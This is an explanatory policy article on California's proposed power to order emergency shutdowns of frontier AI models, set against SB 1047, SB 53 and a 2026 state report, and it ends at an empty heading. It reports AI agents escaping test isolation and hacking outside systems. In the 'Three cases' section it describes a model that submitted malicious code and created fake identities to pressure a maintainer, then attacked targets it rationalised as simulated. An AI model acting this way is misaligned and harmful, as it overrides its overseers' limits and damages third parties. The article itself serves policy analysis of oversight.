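# California's proposed power to order the emergency shutdown of dangerous AI models

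## How California came to propose a shutdown power

California's proposed shutdown power would let the state order an artificial intelligence company to stop a model that poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. The company would have to obey at once, and courts would review the order afterwards. The power is not law. The California Government Operations Agency (GovOps) recommended it in "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report dated 16 November 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom released two days later.

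The companies in question build frontier models, which California law defines as general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access over the internet can stop serving the model. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, as with an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies. A deployed model is one that customers or the company's own staff are using, rather than one still in training. Many models now work as agents, pursuing a goal through a long series of actions on computers with little supervision.

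### SB 1047 and the first shutdown clause

In February 2024, Senate Bill 1047 became the first bill before California's Legislature to require that developers be able to switch off a frontier model. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and bills as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, and expensively modified versions of them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

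A full shutdown meant stopping the training of the model, as well as the model itself and all its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. If a company sold access to a model, hosted a customized version for a bank and was training the model further, it would have needed a way to stop all of that promptly. The requirement did not cover a copy that a stranger had downloaded, because the developer did not control it.

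The bill would also have required firms that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer was renting enough capacity to train a covered model. This would have given someone other than the developer the practical means to stop a model.

The bill, though, would not have given the state control of either switch. The developer would have written its own safety protocol, describing in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, and would have had to weigh the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside GovOps, but its job would have been to approve regulations and guidance. If a company ignored its duties, the Attorney General could have sued. If the violation had caused harm or posed an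 imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The Attorney General could also ask the court for an injunction. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A judge might therefore have ordered a company to take a model offline. SB 1047 required companies to be able to shut down their models, but if a company refused to do so, the state would have had to file a case, allege a violation and persuade a judge to order it.

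Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The think tank R Street quotes two of his reasons: regulation of AI should rest on "empirical evidence and science", and the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. The second reason refers to the way the bill classified models by the size and cost of their training, regardless of how people used them. A model that drafted emails would have carried the same duties as an equally large one that helped to run a power grid. Neither reason implies that a shutdown capability would fail or that companies should not have one, so the veto left Newsom free to return to the idea.

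### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

In the same year, Newsom convened a group of AI researchers and other experts to supply the evidence he had found lacking. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) appeared in June 2025 and drew on empirical research, historical analysis and modeling. Newsom thanked the experts in a statement and said that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies (Governor of California, 2025).

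The experts outlined an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the problem this approach addresses. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate AI too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. The proposed solution is to produce better evidence while the technology develops. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get the means to check the companies' claims.

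Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned this approach into law. Newsom signed it in 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that develop frontier models and have annual gross revenue above $500 million. Their main duty, as a California Assembly analysis summarizes it, is to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach specified high-risk situations. The law centers on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will cause mass casualties or very large property damage.

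SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), usually within 15 days but within 24 hours when the danger is imminent. The law protects employees who report certain dangers from retaliation, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break the rules.

SB 53 omitted the vetoed bill's full-shutdown clause. It does not require developers to be able to shut their models down, and it does not let the state order a shutdown. If a company tells Cal OES that a model is out of control, the act gives the office no means of stopping the model. The omission fits the law's purpose, which was to inform later policy, and even experts sympathetic to the law were not pressing for a shutdown power. Eight days before Newsom released the GovOps report, Ziosi and colleagues summarized what California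 still needed. They listed a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research, but not an emergency shutdown power.

### The incidents of 2026

Newsom's stated reason for going further was a series of cases in which AI agents left the environments where companies were testing them and attacked outside systems. The best-documented case involves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives the company's account. OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' skill at cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems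 of Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target.

In August OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", in a statement that Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes at length. The company wrote that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get past technical barriers, coordinate through unapproved routes and do dangerous things "that no human directed". OpenAI has little to gain by admitting this about its own product, so its account deserves more weight than a politician's summary.

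Other accounts are broader but less detailed. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, describes high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. Newsom's office refers to dozens of incidents. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on the same day as California's report. It describes agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and its chapter on gaps in regulation has a section headed "Power to stop".

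These break-ins fall well short of the mass casualties in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The argument for a shutdown power depends on what the same behavior might do in more capable agents or against more fragile targets. Nobody can order a shutdown until someone notices the behavior, and according to Newsom, some of the agents hacked other companies for months before anybody noticed.

Under existing law, the state can sue. The week the report was released, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which had happened in the summer. He alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. A shutdown order is meant to be used while a breach is still going on.

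### The "kill switch" order and the report

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed the order that produced the report. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave GovOps 59 days, until 16 November, to advise him on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amending the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. Newsom listed four changes that GovOps had to consider:

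- placing independent verification organizations (IVOs) inside the offices of large frontier developers to conduct periodic audits and evaluations;
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file independently verified;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that the switch works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to take in loss-of-control events, in which a model acts outside the limits that its developer or user set and they cannot readily stop it.

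IVOs are state-approved private bodies that check AI models and companies for safety risks. Newsom had signed the law that created this legal category, SB 813, earlier the same month. His order gave GovOps until May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO.

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as a revival of parts of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years before. That description fits the kill switch. Both the order and the bill contemplated a switch that companies would have to build, and the order's main addition was an outside check on whether it worked. Newsom did not ask GovOps to consider who should be able to use the switch.

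Newsom named four advisers five days later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive, was the White House's first Chief Digital Officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, of Stanford University, studies the governance of frontier science and technology and has advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute. The four advised GovOps, which wrote the report.

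None of them was skeptical of regulation when they began the work. When Nelson was appointed, she said the right question was how to govern AI, not whether to. When the report came out, Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quoted Reich's complaint that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than the developer's models. The report is better evidence of how supporters of a shutdown power think it should work than of whether California needs one.

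GovOps moved away from a single on-off switch and, Newsweek reports, proposes several layers of intervention instead. Each covered company would have to draw up a risk containment protocol, a plan for restricting or stopping its models at several levels, and the protocol would have to be verified. Separately, the state would gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the protocols and the shutdown authority as parts of one proposal.

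The way companies run these models helps explain the case for layers. A company runs many copies of a frontier model's weights at once. Some answer customers, some act as agents on long tasks, and some are used in internal tests. In the Hugging Face incident the danger came from agents in a test, and halting them need not have interrupted anyone's use of ChatGPT. A full stop also has drawbacks, and SB 1047 told developers to consider its effect on critical infrastructure. Someone who can only stop everything or nothing will probably hesitate, which is dangerous in an emergency.

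The power to give orders addresses a different problem, that a company may have a working switch and decline to use it. Taking down a flagship product would reduce the company's revenue and hurt its reputation, while most of the people harmed by leaving it running would be outside the company. Johnson describes the shutdown power as one for cases where companies refuse to contain systems that go awry. Under SB 1047, the only remedy for refusal was a lawsuit. An order would still do little if the company had no working way to carry it out, which is why the power is paired with the protocol. For safety failings that do not call for a shutdown, GovOps proposes a corrective-action order, which would require a company to fix the problem. The company could contest the order in court before it took effect.

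Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, had assumed that the kill-switch part would be "kind of silly / not useful" but found that it contained useful ideas about how emergency shutdown authority should work. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise that the governor's office selected, so it is not evidence of wider opinion.

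According to Lost Coast Outpost (2026), which reprinted Johnson's article, besides the shutdown power GovOps recommends state standards for safety, security and transparency, mandatory testing by licensed IVOs, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, wider protection for whistleblowers, and a surcharge on auditing fees to fund public computing. The recommendations would also require companies to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, and allow the government to limit the use of AI to design AI. Legislators can introduce bills on any of these proposals from 7 December, when they return to Sacramento.

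## What would trigger a shutdown order

Under the GovOps recommendation, the state could order a shutdown only if there is a "credible reason" to think that a model poses an imminent threat of a catastrophic risk or a major loss-of-control event, and if the company "cannot or will not address" the threat. The governor's press release shortens these conditions to "in an emergency", which makes the power sound broader than GovOps described.

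California law already defines one of these terms, catastrophic risk. If a legislator copied the rest of the test into a bill without defining it, officials and judges would have to work out what it means.

### Catastrophic risk

The definition comes from SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives it in full. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a frontier developer building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. What the developer does must threaten to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. All the harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

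- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes some risks however large the harm might be:

- risks from information that the model outputs, if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose AI model);
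- risks from lawful activity of the federal government;
- risks of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Some very large harms fall outside this definition. If a model helps a thousand separate fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses total $2 billion, but no single incident exceeds $1 billion. Or suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, and more than 50 patients die. The attack does not count as unsupervised conduct because a human supervised it, and the model did not evade its user's control because it followed the user's instructions. If the criminal had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the state could argue that the model had evaded its developer's control, but that is a strained reading of "evades".

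The phrase "imminent threat of a catastrophic risk" in GovOps's trigger is also ambiguous. A catastrophic risk is already a risk, so the phrase literally means a threat of a risk, and "imminent" could describe either the start of the risk or the harm itself. Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model tomorrow, and the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The risk would begin tomorrow, but any deaths might be a year away. The state could act today under the literal reading, but not if "imminent" describes the deaths. GovOps probably did not intend this ambiguity, but a court would have to resolve it unless the Legislature does so first.

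### How near and how certain

SB 53 uses the word "imminent" in its reporting rules, for incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and does not define it there either. One way to define it is to count harm as imminent if it is likely within hours or days. This definition suits a cyberattack by AI agents, which can unfold in minutes, but not biological weapons. A model may finish helping someone make a weapon months before the weapon is released, and shutting the model down after that would not remove the information it had already provided.

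The alternative is to ask whether now is the last good chance to prevent the harm. A threat would then count as imminent if the harm, or the model's irreversible contribution to it, would probably come before a slower corrective-action order could get through a court challenge. This definition fits the purpose of an emergency power better than a fixed number of hours, but it has the awkward result that more threats would qualify when the courts are slower.

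"Credible reason" describes how strong the evidence must be. In everyday English, it suggests a fairly low standard, a believable ground for concern even if the danger will probably not materialize. But it is not one of the familiar standards of proof in American law, such as reasonable suspicion for a brief police stop, probable cause for an arrest, or "more likely than not" in an ordinary civil case. An engineer's email saying that a model has broken out of its test environment might be enough if logs came with it. Without the logs, one official could find the email credible and another could reasonably want to confirm it first.

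The standard also has to cover evidence expressed as a rate. If a model does something dangerous in three out of a hundred test runs with its safeguards off, that is solid evidence about the test but much weaker evidence about the product customers use. A statute could help by specifying whether it requires credible evidence that the model can cause the harm, that it tends to, or that it is about to. Evaluators mostly produce evidence for the first two.

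GovOps applied the word "major" to loss-of-control events. If "major" meant more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, this half of the trigger would add almost nothing, because SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct already includes evading control. So GovOps must have had smaller events in mind, but how much smaller is unclear. SB 53 separately requires companies to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident. A single injury would meet that threshold, which is sensible for requiring a report but low for halting a product with millions of users.

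Counting injuries may be the wrong way to define "major." An agent might keep emailing customers after its user tells it to stop, or a thousand agents might lock engineers out of the servers the agents run on. Neither event need hurt anyone, but the lockout takes away the company's means of stopping whatever the agents do next. The definition could instead be based on how many copies are out of control, whether the model can move its weights to outside machines, and how many of the company's containment measures have already failed.

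### When a company "cannot or will not" act

The second condition gives the company the first chance to deal with the danger. "Will not" covers the refusals that Johnson describes. GovOps also included companies that are willing to act but unable to. If a company truly cannot stop its model, ordering it to do so achieves nothing. Including such companies is useful only if they have a cruder option they have not taken, such as cutting power to a data center when they cannot halt particular agents, or if the order can also reach someone else who can act, such as the firm that owns the servers.

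It is easier to judge whether a company can stop a model if that ability has been checked beforehand. A July 2025 California Assembly analysis describes amendments to SB 53 that would have required developers to disclose whether they kept the ability to shut down a model under their control. The enacted law does not require that disclosure. According to Johnson, GovOps now recommends going further and requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency. If a company had recently failed such a demonstration, it would be easy to conclude that it "cannot" stop its model.

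"Will not" is harder to establish, because few companies will simply refuse. A company is more likely to reply that it has investigated and sees no danger, or that it will have a fix ready in a few days. It may already have installed a filter that blocks most of the dangerous requests. GovOps leaves open who would decide whether the company had addressed the threat, and how long the company would have before silence or delay counted as refusal. The word "address" matters too, since a company can address a threat without shutting anything down.

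The proposed risk containment protocols could make this judgment easier. If a company's verified protocol required staff to halt all agents within an hour of a confirmed escape, and agents were still running after two hours, officials could point to the missed deadline instead of arguing about the company's state of mind. This would work only for dangers the protocol covered. It would also give companies a reason to write lenient protocols, so whoever verified them would have to check that the deadlines were strict enough.

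### Which companies and models the power would reach

SB 53 defines large frontier developers by computing and revenue. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, including the original training run and later fine-tuning or other modifications. The revenue threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, up from $100 million in the July 2025 draft. Most of the act's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Soon after the act passed, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the act covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

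Revenue is an imperfect guide to which companies can build something dangerous. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale has almost no revenue, yet it can buy as much computing power as an established rival. A company whose sales surge in March does not count as large until the following January. GovOps proposes a test based on what a company spends, which would cover the well-funded startup before it had any customers. A bill would have to specify which spending counts. Computing is the obvious candidate, but a company can rent it, own it or receive it from a partner in exchange for shares, and each arrangement appears differently in the accounts.

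The computing threshold can also miss dangerous models, because it measures the computing used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. In its findings for SB 53, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. A model that a biology laboratory trained only on genetic sequences could fall outside the act both because it used too little computing and because it is not a general-purpose model.

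The shutdown trigger would have the same limit if a bill borrows SB 53's definition unchanged, since only a frontier model can pose a "catastrophic risk" under that definition. The Legislature could instead let the state halt any model that threatens harm on that scale, however its developer trained it. There is a good case for this, because the harm does not depend on how many operations went into training the model. But the smaller company would have had no duty to write a risk containment protocol or show that its off switch worked, so it might be unprepared to carry out an emergency order. The governor's release promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", which could include some preparation for a shutdown.

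Coverage also depends on who trained the model. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the law regulates those who "trained or initiated the training" of frontier models. A business that downloads an open-weight frontier model and uses it to run a thousand agents is not a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. An order addressed to the original developer would leave that business's copies running.

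SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify that it applies. Those are good reasons to keep a simple number such as 10^26 for routine duties, but they carry less weight for an emergency power, where the model already exists and the state has a particular reason to worry about it. The required yearly review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

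### Three cases

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, AISI (2026) reported, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Programmers call this a supply-chain attack, because malicious code in one component can reach everyone who installs software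 that contains it.

The attack failed and AISI found no real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team then reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

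Suppose California had had its shutdown power that week. Anthropic is a covered company, and a cyberattack that no human directed is on SB 53's list of conduct. Whether the attack threatened $1 billion of damage depends on how widely people use the software. But the definition concerns a *developer's* development, storage, use or deployment of its model, and AISI was running this one. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outside body mainly for evaluation is not deployment, so the state would probably have had to argue that outside testing is part of developing a model.

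The order would fail on the second condition in any case. AISI controlled the tests and could end them, and it has since tightened its security and monitoring. Nothing in these reports suggests that Anthropic refused to address a continuing danger. The condition could have been met if the model had still been making fake accounts and whoever was running it had refused to stop it.

The follow-up research is more troubling than the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An official looking for a "credible reason" should therefore give little weight to a model's own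 explanation that it thought the target was fake. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so if this behavior justified shutting down Mythos 5, it would be hard to explain why the state should leave the others running.

A deployed model that gives expert help with a biological weapon would be a better case for a shutdown order. Suppose an evaluator finds that a popular chatbot will guide a user through growing and spreading a dangerous virus, correcting mistakes along the way. Nobody has died, and nobody is known to have tried it. Such help is the first item on SB 53's list, and it could cause far more than 50 casualties. The company would probably invoke the exclusion for public information, arguing that everything the chatbot told the evaluator is in published papers. Even if each fact is published, the chatbot may have given help that no paper contains, such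 as explaining why a particular user's experiment failed. The state would want a biologist to compare the conversations with the literature, and officials may not have time for that.

Imminence is the harder element here. The state has a strong case if "imminent" means that the chance to prevent harm is slipping away, because anybody could ask the chatbot the same questions now. If it means that a particular person is close to releasing a virus, the state has no case and probably won't have one until it is too late. Whether the state could order a shutdown would then depend on the company's response. The company might block the dangerous topics within hours, and if the evaluator could no longer get the answers, the threat would have been addressed without a shutdown. If users kept finding ways around the block, the "cannot" part of the test would begin to apply. If the company denied that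 there was a problem and left the chatbot as it was, the state could order a shutdown under almost any reading of the test except the narrowest reading of "imminent".

In the last case, a developer notices alarming behavior and pauses the model before the state hears of it, much as OpenAI did with some of its work in the autumn of 2026. A shutdown order would be unnecessary because the company has already addressed the threat. GovOps's wording is good in this respect because it gives a worried company a reason to act early and keep control of the restart.

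Pausing a model may not end the risk, though. The company might cut off its customers while its own staff keep using the model to write code, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's own use. The definition also covers storage, so weights on an idle server could still pose a catastrophic risk if thieves were about to copy them. And because the company could restart the model within days, the state could issue a corrective-action order requiring repairs before a restart. The company could contest that order while the model stayed off, but if it restarted the model during the court case, the state would have to show again that the threat was imminent.

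The power to order a shutdown also poses a danger to companies, because an official who holds it can pressure a company by telephoning to suggest that it pause. A company that agrees has no order to contest, even if the evidence was poor. A statute could reduce this pressure by requiring officials to put such requests in writing and state their evidence.

### Would the standard work under pressure?

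Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, objects that terms such as "emergency" are "standards of judgment, not measurements". It argues that if nobody has settled the criteria beforehand, the person with the authority will have to settle them during a crisis, with whatever evidence is available. It makes the same complaint about a federal bill. The article worked from the governor's summary, and GovOps's fuller wording partly answers the objection, because officials would know that they had to ask about evidence, timing, scale and the company's response. But each of those is still a matter of judgment, and two careful officials could disagree about the chatbot case above.

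Vagueness also hurts companies, because they cannot tell which events their protocols should prepare for or what they must do to avoid state intervention. They may pause too readily, or put less in writing because they believe an internal memo about a frightening test result would count as "credible reason".

The remedy implied by the objection is a list of observable events. Bureau of AI suggests some that a business could use internally to decide when to escalate a problem: a model acting outside its test environment, deceptive outputs, and unexpected autonomy in research work. These are reasonable internal warning signs, but they would constantly set off state shutdowns if used as triggers. The AISI incident involved the first two, yet it caused no harm and no company refused to act.

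A list can also be too narrow, and SB 53 provides an example. It has a precise list of critical safety incidents, which consists of:

- unauthorized access to, or changes to or removal of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its *developer's* controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

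Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger who maintained a software project, and nobody was hurt. On the published facts, its attack fits none of these descriptions, although the state would plainly want to hear about such an event. The Legislature wrote the list in 2025, and the gap that appeared within a year is the best argument for general language. People who draft lists work from the dangers they have already thought of, and a shutdown power that covered only those would be least useful when something surprising happened.

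That argument supports having a general clause, but not relying on it alone. A statute could name some situations in which the state may presume an imminent threat, such as a model copying its weights to machines its developer does not control, and let officials act outside the list if they explain in writing why the danger is comparable. The list would give officials a definite test in foreseeable cases. In other cases, the written explanation, which could be short, would at least make them state what they believed and why. Officials could also work through invented cases together and argue about them, which would help them apply the word "imminent" more consistently in a real emergency.

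### False alarms and late orders

How much evidence the state should want depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause a disaster if nobody stops it, *H* the cost of the disaster, and *C* the cost of a shutdown, including lost sales and the disruption to customers. If a shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster, then ordering one is cheaper on average whenever

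*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

A shutdown that costs $100 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster, the threshold in SB 53, is worth ordering once the probability of the disaster passes 10 percent. If the shutdown would only halve the chance of disaster, because copies of the model are already elsewhere, the probability has to pass 20 percent. For an epidemic that would cost $100 billion, a fully effective shutdown is worth ordering once the probability passes 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a standard of "more likely than not" would be much too strict for the worst dangers, and why "credible reason" should be read as requiring only a low probability.

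If the state gave every order at a 10 percent chance of disaster, nine orders in ten would halt a model that was never going to cause one. Each order might be right on the evidence available, but nearly all would look like mistakes afterward. After two or three of these, officials would hesitate to give the next order. In the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent as AI improves, which would give officials more chances to order needless shutdowns and to miss necessary ones.

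The harm from a mistaken shutdown is easier to undo than the harm from a late one. A company can restart a model that the state halted by mistake, although it may have lost customers, and a hospital that relied on the model may have faced serious disruption. A late order may achieve nothing. If a model has already copied its weights to outside machines or talked someone through making a weapon, stopping the company's own copies does not reverse that. This favors acting early, especially where the danger could spread beyond the company's control.

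An imminence requirement favors waiting if a few more hours would settle whether the model is dangerous. When an evaluator can rerun a test by the afternoon and the harm is unlikely to occur before next week, shutting the model down this morning would achieve very little. Imminence belongs in the trigger because it separates the cases in which officials have time to learn more from those in which they don't.

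The state can also partly control how much disruption a shutdown causes. An order that expired after two days, unless officials renewed it with better evidence, would cause much less disruption than an open-ended one. If a statute also let the state order one of the lower levels in a company's risk containment protocol, officials could do so on weak evidence and order a full shutdown only if they knew more or the lower level had failed.

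## How the state would learn that a model is dangerous

An official needs evidence to order a shutdown, and most of it starts out inside the company. The company has the logs of what its agents did, the test results, and the engineers who can interpret them. Outsiders sometimes notice a problem first, as AISI did when it saw data leaving its own test system. But a victim of a cyberattack usually sees only the attack, and may not know that an AI model carried it out, or which one.

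### Incident reports

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its list of incidents is poorly suited to a shutdown power. A shutdown is supposed to prevent harm, and every event on the list except a model's deception of its own developer counts only once harm has occurred. For example, if thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet hurt anyone with them, SB 53 does not require the company to tell the state.

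A company must tell Cal OES about an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the act's text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must report the incident within 24 hours, but it can send that report to any suitable authority, such as a police force. Cal OES may therefore not hear of the danger for another two weeks.

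The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose AI agents are breaking into the controls of a water utility, but nobody is ill yet and the agents have not deceived their developer. Thousands of people may be in imminent danger, but SB 53 does not require the developer to report the break-in. Other laws might require a report.

GovOps recommends a general reporting deadline of 48 hours, shortened to 24 hours when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. It would add loss-of-control events to the list and require companies to report attempts to steal model weights even if nobody is hurt. The state would then learn about the stolen weights. It would also learn about the water utility incident if the agents had escaped their developer's control, but the company might still not have to report it if they were following a criminal's instructions.

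With only two days, a company will often have to report before it understands what happened. That is acceptable because SB 53 already lets companies amend their reports. In its first report, a company could say that agents left a test environment, that engineers have halted them, and that nobody yet knows how they got out. A bigger problem is that Cal OES could receive thousands of trivial reports, and might overlook a serious one, if "loss of control" included every agent that kept working for a minute after its user told it to stop.

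SB 53 requires the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, why it must be reported, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. An official considering a shutdown would also need to know whether the model is still running and what the company has done to contain it.

A shorter reporting deadline does not help if the company has not noticed the problem, because the deadline is counted from discovery. Some of the agents behind the 2026 break-ins went undetected for months. In such cases the victim may be the first to report the problem, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to Cal OES. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. If the Legislature creates a shutdown power, it should probably require Cal OES to review reports from organizations that say an AI agent is attacking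 them.

Another provision could leave California without any report. Cal OES may let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if that rule does not require them to notify California. This made sense when reports were meant to provide evidence for later policy, but once the state can order a shutdown, it needs to receive the reports itself.

A shutdown power would also give companies a new reason not to report problems, because a report could lead to an order that takes their main product offline. A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for counting as "large". The act sets no penalty for smaller developers. A company that expected to lose more than $1 million from a shutdown might decide not to report, especially if it thought nobody else would find out.

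### Independent verification organizations

Outside auditors could catch dangers that a company misses or hides. Under SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an AI auditor that wants to become an IVO must submit its qualifications and its proposed tests and methods. GovOps must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status, for instance over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

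The act gave GovOps until 1 January 2028 to publish the application criteria, but the California Governor's September order moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027. Organizations can apply only after the criteria are published, and GovOps will then need time to assess the applicants. If the Legislature passed a shutdown law early in 2027, the state would probably have to rely on other sources of evidence during the law's first months.

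A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), GovOps must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and GovOps can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Newsom's order also brings the agency's work on this law forward to 1 December 2027.

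Under either law, the state would learn little about a dangerous model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, described it as a "voluntary flexible framework". No developer has to hire an IVO, and the act gives IVOs no right to see a company's models or records. IVOs must report to GovOps and the Legislature every year, but only about their own methods, governance, funding and application details. If an IVO found that a chatbot would help people build biological weapons, SB 813 would not require the IVO to tell anyone in government.

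California has considered stronger rules before. A draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor any materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and have the results sent to the Attorney General. The Legislature dropped these requirements before passing the act, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) recounts.

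GovOps now recommends making outside checks mandatory. The California governor's release calls for independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". The earlier stages matter because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, so a check just before release would have come too late.

A verifier's findings depend on what it has access to. Illinois's legislature passed a bill in May 2026 that gives auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for a yearly compliance audit. Anthropic has proposed that evaluators get the developer's most capable models, unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to their questions, and that they be largely free to publish their concerns.

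An evaluator who visited once a year would be too slow in an emergency. A verifier working on site, as Newsom had asked GovOps to consider, could read the logs as they came in and learn of a model's escape at about the same time as the company's engineers. For the state to find out too, a bill would have to require the verifier to call the state directly when it finds an imminent danger, without waiting for the company's permission.

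### Company documents and employees

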